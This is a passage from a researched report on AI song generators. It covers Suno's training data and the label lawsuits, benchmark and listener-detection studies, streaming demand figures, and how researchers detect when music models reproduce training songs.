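Suno disclosed the source of its training data in stages, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* (2026). In its first answer to the record labels, in August 2024, Suno said it had trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" accessible on the open internet, but it didn't name a source. In May 2025 it told the labels that it had downloaded audio files from YouTube with open-source tools such as YT-DL and YT-DLP. In a filing on 1 September 2026 it formally admitted the downloading, naming only YT-DLP, and said the recordings numbered in the tens of millions.

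Suno repeated the admission on 20 October in its answer to the labels' second suit, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). It referred to "millions" of recordings, which is vaguer than the earlier figure but consistent with it.

The labels say that Suno obtained many of their recordings by saving streams as permanent files (stream-ripping), and that it bypassed YouTube's technical protection to do so. Suno denies that it acted unlawfully.

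In these admissions, Suno did not say what share of its audio came from YouTube or how many of the recordings were commercial releases. If "tens of millions" means twenty million songs of 3.5 minutes each, they would total about 1.2 million hours, more than any collection in the table except Qwen-Music's. But it could also mean fifty million, and some of the files may be short or amateur.

The labels' count is much smaller. Their first complaint named 560 recordings as illustrations because, they say, Suno would not reveal what it had trained on. They then got access to the training data in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side has to hand over evidence, and used it to identify the 60,202 recordings in the second suit, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). That would be 0.3% of twenty million, but it is a poor estimate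 of how much of Suno's data belongs to Universal and Sony, since the list contains only recordings that they found and chose to sue over. Suno says it does not know who owns them.

Less is on record about Udio's sources. Udio and Suno answered the labels' first complaints in August 2024. The Recording Industry Association of America, the labels' trade body, interpreted those answers as an admission, saying that the two had "finally admitted their massive unlicensed copying", according to Law360's *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits*. Complete Music Update (2026) reported Sony's claim that Udio took many of its training recordings from YouTube. In July 2026 Sony filed a second suit against Udio over 30,117 recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again, asserting over 30,000 recordings*.

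Outsiders seldom learn even this much without a lawsuit. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* lists 105 systems, and for 43 of them it gives the data source only as undisclosed, in-house or collected from the web. Only 20 had a stated licence or a Creative Commons collection. Creative Commons licences let anyone reuse a work on conditions that its owner sets in advance. Qwen-Music's developers gave the size of their collection but not its origin.

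### Open, synthetic and licensed music

In their amended complaint of August 2026, quoted in MLex's *Record companies file second amended US copyright complaint against Suno* (2026), the labels argue that Suno's service "can only work the way it does" by copying vast quantities of recordings. Even if they are right, this would show only that a song generator needs a lot of professional music. A company could still get that music with permission, or look for a substitute.

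Openly licensed collections are the cheapest substitute. Stability AI trained Stable Audio Open, a model anyone can download, only on Creative Commons audio. The model generates sound from a text description and does not sing a user's lyrics, so it is weak evidence of whether the same material could produce a Suno-style song. In 2022, Scott Hawley of Harmonai doubted that it could, because the freely usable audio his group had collected contained very little commercial pop.

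Open collections also need checking, because people sometimes upload music that isn't theirs. For the later Stable Audio 3, the developers combined licensed music from the AudioSparx library with Creative Commons recordings from the website Freesound. They used software to find Freesound files that resembled music, had a content-detection company check those files, and removed the ones it recognised as copyrighted. According to the tutorial, this filtering doesn't prove that the developers cleared every right.

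Training on synthetic music is a newer option. The developers of Muse, an open song generator, trained it on a collection of generated songs that they have released under a licence. Generated songs are convenient because they come with lyrics and descriptions, though the audio may not follow these exactly. However, the model that generated them was itself trained on recordings. If those recordings were unlicensed, the synthetic collection depends indirectly on commercial music, even when every file in it carries a valid licence. The collection may also pass on the older model's faults, such as garbled words.

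Several developers have also trained on licensed music. Meta trained MusicGen on about 20,000 hours of it, and the developers of Diff-A-Riff, a tool for music producers, used a licensed catalogue. Both models show that a moderately sized licensed collection is enough for instrumental clips and production work, but full songs with convincing vocals in any popular style are harder to generate.

### Suno v6

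Suno released v6 on 9 September 2026. Its chief product officer, Jack Brody, said the company trained v6 "entirely from scratch", on different data from its earlier models and without any from Universal or Sony (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG*, 2026). He said the data came from music that partners had licensed and from Suno's users.

Suno says that "user data" means preferences, not the audio that users upload. It makes two versions of a song for each request and records signals about which one the user preferred. The preference tuning described earlier needs this kind of comparison. More than 100 million people have used Suno, so the company has far more of this data than an academic group could collect.

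At first, most of the licensed music may have come from Warner, which chose the recordings it handed over. BMG's music had only begun to go into the models at the launch, and the distributor Believe said the day before that music from its participating artists would follow. Brody told Axios that the initial training combined licensed Warner music and user data. The total number of hours is unknown. In *Introducing v6*, Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026), names the partners but does not say how much music was used.

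When asked how v6 could be better without the two largest labels' recordings, Brody said that much of what improves a model is "not the data it is trained on" but the architecture and the tuning to users' preferences. The experiments on LeVo 2 give him some support, because preference tuning improved its musicality far more than 300,000 extra hours of music did. But LeVo 2's developers varied only the amount of music, so they didn't test what happens when a developer removes the recordings of most of the best-known singers and producers of the past sixty years.

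**Independent comparisons.** The best outside evidence on v6 comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Its evaluators hear two tracks made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and choose the one they prefer. According to its *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the company matches the loudness of the tracks, and evaluators must listen to at least ten seconds of each before voting. It converts the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The gap between two models' ratings predicts how often evaluators will prefer one model's track to the other's.

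Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1* ranks Suno's v6 first among 13 models for songs with vocals, with a score of 1,144 (95% interval 1,126 to 1,162). The free version, v6-mini, is second at 1,132, and a rival service's Mureka V9.5 is third at 1,102. Under the usual Elo formula, the 42-point gap means evaluators would prefer v6 to Mureka V9.5 about 56% of the time. If Suno's description of its licensed data is accurate, v6 reached the top of this ranking without Universal's or Sony's recordings in that data.

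The ranking doesn't show whether v6 is better than Suno's earlier models v5 and v5.5, because it includes neither. On an older list, Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*, Mureka V9 scores 1,177, v5.5 scores 1,171 and v5 scores 1,137. On the new vocal list, v6 is 81 points ahead of Mureka V9. This isn't enough to show progress from v5.5 to v6, because the older list ranked instrumental music by public votes, while the new one ranks songs with vocals by the votes of selected evaluators. Suno may just do better against Mureka on songs with vocals.

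The v5.5 model may also be too weak a baseline for v6. Zinstrel reports in *What If We're Wrong About Suno?* that daily Suno users on Discord and Reddit heavily criticised it as a step backward. Public voters on the instrumental list rated it above v5, but complaints about vocals would not show up there. A fair test of v6 should include v5 as well.

Suno has made that test harder by retiring its older models, so a new study would have to use saved songs. Some should exist, because in May 2026 Lei and colleagues had professionals rate 200 songs made with v5. Anyone with those recordings and their prompts could run the prompts through v6 and have a blind panel judge both sets.

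Even a clear win for v6 would show only a limited amount. Suno changed the data, architecture and tuning together, so nobody outside the company can tell whether v6 would have been better still with Universal's and Sony's recordings. v6 was also trained on a major label's commercial catalogue. At most, its success would suggest that a company can make a leading model without every major catalogue, and that it can get a useful catalogue with permission.

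### The dispute over where v6 comes from

Universal and Sony reject Suno's claim that it made a clean start with v6. In their complaint of 18 September 2026, they call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree", as Schwarzkopp reports. They argue that the value of their recordings passed into Suno's earlier models, then into the songs those models generated, and then into v6. They also allege that Suno used knowledge distillation, which here means training a new model to reproduce what an earlier one had learned.

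Their argument draws on Suno's statements. According to Schwarzkopp, Mikey Shulman said on a *Billboard* podcast that v6 builds on the outputs, experience and user data of previous versions. Brody told Axios that Suno had used "technical and preference learnings" from its earlier models. Suno's terms of service allow it to use what users submit and generate to improve its models. None of this proves that Suno trained v6 on old outputs, and in its October answer Suno denied the allegations that it did not expressly admit.

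The disputed music's possible influence on v6 depends on what Suno carried over from earlier models. If its engineers reused only what they had learned about building models, such as which compression setting works best, v6 need not have inherited any trace of a particular recording. If they trained v6 on audio generated by v5, it could have directly learned v5's voices, arrangements and production styles, some of which came from unlicensed recordings.

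Whether training on preference data counts as training on earlier models' outputs depends on the method. A record that a user preferred version A to version B contains almost no music, but in direct preference optimisation, the common method, the software has to process both songs. If Suno tuned v6 this way on its old comparisons, it trained v6 on outputs of the earlier models. Alternatively, Suno could have used the old comparisons to train a separate model that scores songs, then tuned v6 on the scores for v6's own new songs. The old outputs would then have shaped the scorer, but v6 would never have processed them. Brody's description fits both methods.

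Suno's internal records could settle how it trained v6. A court or an auditor would need a list of the training files and their sources, the code and settings for each stage of training, evidence of whether the starting parameters were random or came from an older model, and a list of the songs used in preference tuning. In the first case, such access raised the labels' count from 560 recordings to more than 60,000. According to the tutorial, as of late October 2026, Suno's announcement of v6 had not come with an independent audit of the training data.

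Testing a model from outside is a weaker alternative. *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference* (2026) is part of research on how to tell whether a recording was in a model's training data without access to the model's internals. Such a test might detect Universal or Sony recordings used directly to train v6. It is badly suited to the labels' main allegation, because a recording that influenced v6 only through an older model's songs would not be in v6's training data.

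Suno's records would not be enough to determine whether v6 would have been worse without the disputed music, or better with more of it. That takes an experiment, as the tutorial also notes. Researchers would train the same architecture several times with the same computing budget and tuning, changing only the collection of music, and listeners would compare the results blind. The versions could use open recordings, licensed repertoire and the unrestricted collection. Each collection should contain the same number of hours of music, because otherwise a larger one could produce better results just by being larger. The panel should also report results by genre, since a catalogue that is unnecessary for ambient music might matter a great deal for chart pop or for regional styles that few open collections cover.

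By the estimate above, three runs the size of SongBloom's would cost less than $20,000 in chip rental. The obstacle is the third collection, which few researchers could assemble without copying the music in dispute. Suno has already done so, but it has little reason to publish a result that might strengthen the labels' case or raise the price they could ask.

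## Whether the songs are good enough to use

Most of the tests described so far compare AI systems with one another. They can show that listeners prefer Suno v6 to Mureka V9.5, but not whether either is good enough for a particular use. A company that wants thirty seconds of background music for an advert needs a clean recording and may not mind if people can tell that a model made it. Someone who releases generated songs under the name of an invented band needs listeners not to notice. Anyone hoping to earn royalties needs people to choose the songs and come back to them. Generated songs now usually sound clean, and listeners often fail to tell them from human work, but the evidence that many people want to hear them is much weaker.

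### Sound quality and musicianship

For years the standard automatic measure was the Fréchet audio distance, which compares a set of generated clips with a set of real recordings. A separate network first turns every clip into a list of numbers that describes its sound. Software then works out the average of those numbers, μ, and how they vary together, Σ, for the real set (r) and the generated set (g):

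distance = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + trace(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

A lower distance is better. If the list had only one number, the distance would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. For example, if real recordings had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and generated clips had an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the distance would be 1 + 1 = 2.

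Developers liked the measure because it took little computing and needed no matching real recording for each generated clip, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*. It had also agreed with human ratings of distorted music better than older measures did. It does much worse on the output of modern generators. *MuQ-Eval* (2026) reports that when the measure uses an older general-purpose audio network to describe the sound, its agreement with listeners' preferences is 0.14 on Kendall's τ. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.14 means agreement on 57% of pairs, slightly better than chance. A newer measure uses a network trained on music and doesn't assume that the numbers describing the sound follow a bell curve. It reaches 0.62, or agreement on 81% of pairs.

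Even the better measures judge fidelity more reliably than musicality. In *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (2025), the newer method ranked clips from an artificial test set perfectly for fidelity (τ = 1.00) but less well for musicality (0.73) and diversity (0.59). All these distances also score a whole collection, so they can't show which of two songs is better.

Developers have therefore trained software to predict how musicians would rate a single song. To collect ratings for *SongBench*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) started with 29 people with professional music backgrounds. They dropped those who could not correctly rank models of clearly different quality, then kept the ten whose ratings best matched those of four senior experts and best distinguished between models. At least three annotators rated each song without knowing where it came from, giving separate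 scores from 1 to 10 for the vocal, instruments, melody, structure, arrangement, mixing and overall musicality. The final collection has 11,717 songs, most of them generated.

Software trained on these ratings is better at ranking systems than individual songs. Its musicality scores correlated with the experts' at 0.98 when Wu and colleagues averaged the scores for each system, and at 0.84 for individual songs. When both songs in a pair came from Suno, it picked the one the experts preferred only 62% of the time, compared with 55% for SongEval, the older scoring model.

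*YuE2* (2026) has the most recent scores for commercial and open systems on the same 192 requests written by real users. SongBench scores go up to 10 and SongEval scores up to 5.

| System | Type | SongBench | SongEval | Phoneme error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mureka 9 | Commercial | 6.94 | 4.41 | 11.7% |
| Suno v5 | Commercial | 6.87 | 4.36 | 8.1% |
| YuE2 | Open | 6.73 | 4.26 | 8.4% |
| Suno v5.5 | Commercial | 6.72 | 4.22 | 6.0% |
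| Suno v6 | Commercial | 6.56 | 4.31 | 7.6% |
| LeVo 2 | Open | 6.32 | 4.02 | 26.1% |
| MiniMax Music 2.6 | Commercial | 6.32 | 4.10 | 24.6% |
| MiniMax Music 3 | Open | 6.28 | 4.10 | 6.3% |
| HeartMuLa | Open | 6.25 | 4.55 | 10.7% |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | Open | 6.01 | 3.85 | 7.5% |
| DiffRhythm 2 | Open | 5.24 | 3.52 | 18.4% |

In April 2026, Wu and colleagues scored every commercial system they tested above every open one (6.4 to 6.9 against 4.9 to 6.0). By September the best open model was level with some of Suno's. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) found mostly proprietary systems in the top five on each of its measures, but other 2026 tests also show commercial systems losing ground. Lei and colleagues' panel preferred LeVo 2 to the commercial MiniMax Music 2.5+ on every aspect it rated. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) reports that Qwen-Music beat Suno v5 and was competitive with v5.5 in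 blind comparisons by professional raters.

The individual columns in the table are less reliable than they look. HeartMuLa has the highest SongEval score, although the musicians in the LeVo 2 test rated it well below Suno v5. HeartMuLa's developers used SongEval to tune the model, so its score is not independent evidence of quality. ACE-Step 1.5 makes fewer phoneme errors than LeVo 2 in the table, but in the LeVo 2 test it made more than twice as many. LeVo 2's developers ran that test, and the YuE2 paper lists ACE Studio, which helped build ACE-Step, among its affiliations.

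*YuE2* reports a listening test against commercial systems. For each request, the YuE2 model generated eight songs, and listeners compared a commercial system's song with the one that SongBench, a software measure, scored highest for musicality. Listeners were evenly split between YuE2 and Suno v5, with about 40% preferring each and the rest calling it a tie. They preferred Suno v6 to YuE2 by 59% to 32%, even though the selected YuE2 songs averaged 6.96 on SongBench and v6's averaged 6.56. Choosing songs by their SongBench score was bound to raise YuE2's average, but it did little to make listeners prefer them.

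The same numbers are indirect evidence that v6 improved on v5, a question the Artificial Analysis ranking leaves open. Counting ties as half a win, v5 won about half of its comparisons with YuE2's best songs and v6 won about 64%. The paper calls the listeners experts, but 289 of the 351 participations came through posts on X, GitHub and Hugging Face, and only 62 were by paid annotators with conservatory training or a background in audio research.

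Software can also miss an improvement that musicians hear easily. Dai and colleagues' joint model scored 6.28 on SongBench, compared with 6.22 for the version that used tokens alone, and 8.30 compared with 8.28 on an automatic measure of production quality. Their small expert panel had rated the joint model's sound quality a full point higher out of five. Chen and colleagues used human assessors for audio quality because they found the available software too imprecise.

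The remaining faults seem to be mostly musical. YuE2 can write a readable score of the melody and chords before generating any sound, and listeners preferred songs made this way to those made without a score by 49% to 35%. In one pair with the same lyrics, the version without a score repeated the same four notes throughout the verse, while the version with one varied the phrase and brought it back an octave higher in the chorus. In *MUSEBENCH*, Guo, Bright and Liu (2026) examined music from ten generators, including Suno and Udio, and found unidiomatic chord progressions, passages that people could not physically play, and regular patterns in the frequencies left by the way the models build up the sound.

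These tests rarely include commercial releases. Wu and colleagues' collection has some professional recordings, but their comparison of systems leaves them out, so it doesn't measure how far Suno is from a well-produced single. The LeVo 2 panel gave Suno v5 an average of 5.72 out of 10 for musicality, which suggests that trained listeners still think its music could be much better.

### Telling the songs from human work

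The best-known listening test is a survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries, which the polling company Ipsos ran in October 2025 for the French streaming service Deezer. Participants heard three tracks and were asked whether each was fully AI-generated, as two of the three were. Deezer (2025) announced that 97% had failed, and Reuters' *Are you listening to bots?* (2025) reported this as 97% of listeners being unable to distinguish AI songs from human ones.

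The test doesn't support that reading. O'Brien points out in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that participants passed only if they judged all three tracks correctly. Someone guessing at random would pass 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so if all 9,000 participants had guessed, about 1,125 should have passed, but only about 270 did. Even someone who judged each track correctly 70% of the time would fail 66% of the time.

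A pass rate well below chance means that participants were not just guessing. Perhaps most of them assumed that music is human unless something sounds wrong. If a listener calls each track AI only 20% of the time, the chance of getting all three right is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%, which is almost exactly the result. The choice of tracks may also have misled people. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock and that the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. Some listeners might have thought the old recording was the odd one out. Deezer's announcement doesn't give results for each track, so neither explanation can be checked. The test suggests that the two AI tracks fooled many people, but two tracks are too few to represent AI music in general.

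Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, ran a more careful test. They used AI songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025, rather than generating their own. The human songs, by independent artists on the website Jamendo, came from a 2019 dataset, compiled before such generators existed. Each participant heard four pairs of one AI song and one human song, and could answer that the first was AI, the second, both, neither, or that they couldn't tell. In two of the pairs, the songs were chosen at random from small pools. In the other two, they were in the same genre and very similar, as measured by software.

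A fifth pair, included as an attention check, matched the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony with a song whose lyrics said it was not human. The researchers kept only the 308 participants who recognised the Beethoven and knew none of the other songs.

When participants picked one song in a pair as AI-generated, they were right 53% of the time if the songs were paired at random, which is not significantly better than guessing. They were right 66% of the time if the two songs were similar, and 75% if the similar songs had lyrics. Similar songs probably make the task easier because listeners can ignore differences in style and compare the singing and sound directly.

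Those percentages leave out the 43% of answers in which people said both, neither or couldn't tell, all of which were wrong or undecided. Counting every answer, participants were right 34% of the time. The advantage of similar pairs is also less certain than the simple percentages suggest. There were only ten such pairs, and the effect was borderline significant (p = 0.10) once Figueiredo and colleagues allowed for some pairs being easier than others.

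Experience helped more clearly. The odds of a right answer were about 3.5 times as high for people who had played an instrument for over ten years as for those who had played for less than a year, and about 2.4 times as high for people who already knew about AI music as for those who didn't. Older participants did worse.

The participants also left 317 comments explaining their choices. Those who commented on the voice, sound or production were more likely to have answered correctly. One person noticed a noise at the end of each word, and others described a robotic singer or poor use of stereo. People also often mentioned lyrics, usually because they made no sense to them, but the researchers did not find that this helped them answer correctly. Many users of AI song generators write their own lyrics, and human songwriters also write lyrics that make no sense.

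Listeners have much less to go on without a voice or a finished production. In *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, Chang and Jing (2026) played 18 short melodies to 71 musically trained people and asked whether a person, an AI or both together had composed each one. The listeners' answers were only weakly related to the truth. If everyone judged all 18 melodies, the published statistic corresponds to an association of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1.

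Some studies compare how good or convincing songs are instead of testing detection. In an online test for *Melody or Machine* (2025), visitors heard two songs and chose the more realistic one. Songs from several generators, including Udio, were rated above the human songs. The Udio songs made for that study had an Elo score of 1,093, against 887 for Udio songs from an earlier collection. Under the usual Elo formula, listeners would choose the later songs about 77% of the time. In *Benchmarking Music Generation Models and Metrics via Human Preference Studies* (2025), participants generally preferred AI songs to human ones, according to Figueiredo and colleagues' summary.

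That second study also took its human-made songs from independent artists on Jamendo. Matching or beating them is an achievement for a generator, but their recordings may have cost little to make, and a song that passes for one of theirs might not pass for an Adele single. A fair test for the record industry would compare generated songs with major-label album tracks that most listeners wouldn't recognise.

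### Whether people want to listen

A few AI acts have found an audience. The Velvet Sundown, a band whose songs, cover art and social media posts all came from AI, had more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025, according to *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*. DW reports that in November 2025 "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, another AI act, reached number one on Billboard's chart of country digital songs, and that Xania Monet, a virtual singer, had singles on the gospel and R&B charts. The country chart counts paid downloads, which few people still buy, so a song can top it with far fewer fans than a streaming hit needs.

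Suno's own figures are much bigger, but they mostly measure demand for making songs. More than 100 million people have tried the service, and its $300 million in yearly revenue would mean about 2.5 million subscribers if each paid $10 a month. Some subscribers surely enjoy the songs they make, and thousands have shared theirs on Reddit, but the revenue doesn't show that anyone else wants to hear them.

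**Uploads and streams.** Deezer publishes the most detailed data on how much AI music reaches a streaming service and how much of it people play. It uses software to identify fully AI-generated tracks, labels them and leaves them out of its recommendations. Daily uploads of these tracks rose from 10,000 in January 2025 to 50,000 that November, or 34% of all uploads. By April 2026 they had reached 75,000, or 44% (Deezer, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, 2026). In June the daily number reached about 90,000, and AI tracks made up more than half of all uploads on peak days. By October, the software had identified more than 42 million tracks since its launch (Deezer, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026).

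AI-generated songs make up a far smaller share of listening than of uploads. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) puts fully AI-generated tracks at 1% to 3% of streams, up from about 0.5% in November 2025. Much of that is streaming fraud, in which people use bots or fake accounts to play tracks and collect the royalties. In 2025, up to 85% of streams of AI tracks were fraudulent, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. If the 85% still holds, real listeners' plays of AI tracks make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer.

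AI music's low share of streams doesn't show that listeners have tried it and rejected it. Deezer doesn't recommend the tracks, which, as the company says, limits how many people come across them. Comparing half of uploads with 1% to 3% of streams is also uneven, because the uploads are all new and the streams include hits from the past sixty years. Most new songs by unknown human artists probably get few plays too. A better comparison would be genuine plays per track for AI and human songs uploaded in the same month, on a service that treats both alike.

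Deezer also has a commercial interest in these numbers. Since January 2026 it has sold its detection software to other companies, and it presents itself to subscribers as the service that tells them what they are listening to. Both are more attractive if AI music is widespread, hard to recognise by ear and mostly fraudulent. Despite the company's alarm about fraud, its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Terroy (2026), in *Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*, that genuine streams of AI songs should earn royalties because the songs bring value to the people who play them.

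**What listeners say.** Ipsos repeated its survey for Deezer in 2026, again with 9,000 adults in the same eight countries (Deezer, 2026). Among people who use streaming services, 61% would listen to a fully AI-generated song at least once out of curiosity, down from 66% a year earlier, and 41% would like to filter such songs out. Of all respondents, 54% think it unacceptable for their favourite artist to make a full track with little human involvement, while 45% would accept the artist using AI to produce, mix or master one. Opinion of AI worsened most in the United States, where the share who consider it a valuable tool for making music fell by 17 points to 37%.

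In the survey's most quoted result, 74% of streaming users think they have no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's records show that 57% of the roughly 53,000 people who joined in October had at least one such track in their library. If both figures applied to the same population, at least 31% of people would be wrong about their own music (74 + 57 − 100).

But the 74% comes from a survey of streaming users in general, while the 57% covers only people who moved to Deezer from other services that month. Some may have switched because AI tracks were turning up in their playlists, which would push the 57% above the average for all streaming users. It also counts people with only one AI track in a library that may hold thousands of songs. The figure still shows that AI music reaches many people who use other services, but not whether they chose it or even noticed it.

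Independent data also suggest that demand is lukewarm. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports on a study by Luminate, a company that tracks music sales and streams. Interest in AI music fell between May and November, mainly because people who had felt positive about it turned negative, and about a third of those surveyed were indifferent. Uploads rose without a matching sustained rise in listening.

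Knowing that a song is AI-generated may itself make it less appealing. *Is there a “mind” behind the music?* found that attributing a piece to AI can suppress the stories that people imagine while listening. Similarly, Lanternier told Terroy that Deezer's subscribers replay an AI song like any other if they enjoy it, "but there is much less attachment to AI artists." If he is right, a generator could take plays away from background playlists without producing stars who sell concert tickets.

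None of these figures cover music that never reaches a streaming service, such as an advert's soundtrack, background music in a game or a songwriter's demo. Buyers of such music often want something that fits a mood and a length, and they don't need an audience to care about the singer. The quality ratings suggest that current systems could produce much of this music, especially systems that output the voice and backing as separate tracks. There is less evidence that people actually use them for it. Suno's subscription revenue may include some from such use, but the total doesn't separate a studio making demos from a parent making a birthday song.

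## When a model reproduces the songs it was trained on

A generated song is unusable in an advert or on an album if it is a near-copy of an existing one. Music models mostly recombine what they learned, but under some conditions they reproduce a particular training song, or enough of it for a listener to identify. Few developers measure how often this happens, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*. The developers who do measure it use such different methods that a finding of "no copies" is sometimes weak evidence.

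### Why one particular song comes back

Training rewards a model for predicting recordings accurately, not for being original. A flow-matching model predicts an average of the training songs that fit its input. If thousands fit, no single song dominates, but if only one fits, the average is that song. Similarly, an autoregressive model, which predicts one token at a time, can learn a continuation exactly if it is the only one that ever followed a certain passage in the training data.

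How well a model learns an item depends partly on how often the item comes up in training. In *Generation or Replication*, Bralios, Wichern and colleagues (2023) studied Tango, a diffusion model that makes ten-second clips of general sounds such as sneezes and snoring. They trained one version on 1,000 clips and another on 5,000, while the released model had been trained on about 45,000. Each model then generated clips from its own training captions. More than 90% of the first model's outputs were almost identical to training clips. For the released model, they estimated 5 to 10 copies per 10,000 outputs. The small models had as many training steps as the released one, so each of the 1,000 clips came up about 45 times as often as a clip in the full set. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of a small collection and repetition.

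A commercial catalogue is far larger, but it repeats some songs much more than others. A hit can appear as a single, on an album, as a remaster and on several compilations. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025), which worked with images, found that a model tends to memorise duplicated items while still generalising from the rest. But duplication doesn't guarantee copying, since Bralios and colleagues found 88 groups of duplicate clips in Tango's training data and no outputs that reproduced them.

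Covers are new recordings of the same composition. When a model trains on fifty versions of a song, the voices and arrangements vary, but the tune and words stay the same. If the model memorises anything, it is likely to be the composition, which it could then reproduce in a new voice. Removing duplicate files wouldn't prevent this, because each cover is a different recording.

Whether a model reproduces a song also depends on the prompt, since a very specific prompt may fit only one song, while "upbeat summer pop" fits thousands. The clearest demonstration is *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the South Korean company Neutune's audit of its own generator, MixAudio. MixAudio generates stems, the separate instrument parts of a track. Instead of text, it takes a short recording as an example for each part and, optionally, the rest of the track as context. One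 output reproduced a training recording that was not among its inputs. When Kim and colleagues generated it again eight times with different random noise or draws, the copy came back every time, but never when they left out the context.

Lyrics are the most specific prompt most users can give. The full lyrics of a famous song identify a single composition, and in the training data they nearly always appeared with the same melody.

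### How researchers detect a copy

Streaming services and video sites use audio fingerprints to look for copied recordings. Software picks out a pattern of prominent frequencies over time and looks it up in a database. This works well for a known recording, even a noisy copy, because the pattern survives. It fails if a new voice sings the same tune over a new arrangement, because the frequencies are different. Fingerprinting therefore detects copies of a sound recording much better than copies of a composition.

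Early tests for copying by music models compared the tokens of a model's output with those of the original song. *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (2023), which introduced MusicGen, gave the model the openings of 20,000 training examples and counted a partial match when at least 80% of the tokens in its five-second continuation were the same as in the original. MusicLM's developers had run a similar test. Both tests compared each continuation only with the song it continued, so they would have missed a copy of any other song.

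Another approach compares embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to describe clips. Similar clips get similar embeddings, but two clips may match only because both are slow piano ballads, which isn't evidence of copying. Version-matching networks are more useful here because developers train them on different recordings of the same song, so they learn to ignore the singer, the key and the arrangement.

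Kim and colleagues' audit allows a direct comparison of these methods. Four search methods each flagged the closest matches among 994 generated stems, 171 in total. Three of the researchers listened to all 171 without knowing which method had flagged them, and confirmed 32 copies. The researchers also ran token tests modelled on those for MusicLM and MusicGen.

| Detector | What it compares | Copies found, out of 32 | False alarms |
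|---|---|---|---|
| musicDNA (Neutune's own) | Composition | 29 | 30 |
| CLEWS | Composition | 22 | 38 |
| MERT | General musical similarity | at most 10 | at least 39 |
| CLAP | General similarity of sound | 1 | 55 |
| MusicLM-style test | Mix of tokens | 1 | at least 33 |
| MusicGen-style test | Exact tokens | 0 | 4 |

The company designed the test in which its own detector came first, which may have favoured that detector, but this is less likely to explain why the general methods failed. Their failure also weakens some earlier evidence that models don't copy their training data. *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (2024) reports that the developers found 5,566 repeated recordings in their training set, generated music from the matching prompts, listened to the 50 outputs closest to the training data and heard no copies. *Stable Audio Open* (2024) reports a similar test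 with 11,000 training prompts, in which the developers also heard no copies. Both teams used CLAP to choose which outputs to listen to, and CLAP found only one of Neutune's 32 copies.

Almost all of those copies reproduced a recording, so the table doesn't show how well the detectors would find a tune in a new voice. Koutsikos, Prokopiou and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing this in *Towards AI-Generated Music Plagiarism Detection as a Version Identification Problem*. Starting from 70 real plagiarism allegations, they cut out 1,219 twenty-second passages and had three generators remake them. With a simple cut-off on similarity, CLEWS caught 95% of the originals that had only a changed pitch or tempo, 31% of the human cases and 15% of the AI remakes. A classifier that used 512 of the embedding's 1,024 numbers separately, along with 24 summary measures, instead of one total distance,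 caught 56.5% of the remakes. But the researchers counted every remake as a copy because of how they had made it, and no listener checked whether the original was still audible, so some of the missed remakes may not sound like copies.

*PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025) also compares melodies note by note, counting the changes needed to turn a generated melody into each of the two closest training melodies. If 2 of its 20 notes differ from the closest melody and 14 from the second closest, the model has probably memorised the closest. If the counts are 10 and 11, the melody is probably just typical of its style. The method needs written notes, so audio would have to be transcribed first, and any transcription errors would count as differences. It could also miss the songs most at risk of being memorised, because a tune that appears twice in the training data has a very close second match.

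Software can also miss a short copied passage in a long song. *Towards Assessing Data Replication in Music Generation with Music Similarity Metrics* (2024) combines four measures in a tool called MiRA, which detects copying reliably once the copied part exceeds about 10% of a clip, or three seconds, but a famous hook can be shorter than that.

Human judgement is closest to what a court would consider. *MelodySim* (2025) cites an analysis of 17 lawsuits, which found that melody mattered most in decisions on plagiarism, followed by the overall impression. Neutune's three listeners agreed on whether a match was a copy in 90% of cases. They disagreed on cases that a court would also find difficult, such as two lines that differed by one syncopated note. But nobody can listen to a catalogue of ten million songs, so people judge only the matches that software has already found.

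### Lyrics that bring back the tune

In *Bob's Confetti*, Roh, Novack and colleagues (2025) gave the open model YuE the exact lyrics of six well-known English songs. An audio language model then rated how similar the results were to the originals, from 0 to 1. Melodic similarity was 0.95 for "Basket Case", "Thinking Out Loud" and "Let It Be", 0.85 for "Billie Jean" and "Empire State of Mind", and 0.40 for "Lose Yourself". For several of these songs, the researchers asked for airy, uplifting female pop, so the style description can't explain the match. On Suno, two Cantonese songs scored 0.99 and 0.90, while nonsense lyrics averaged 0.10.

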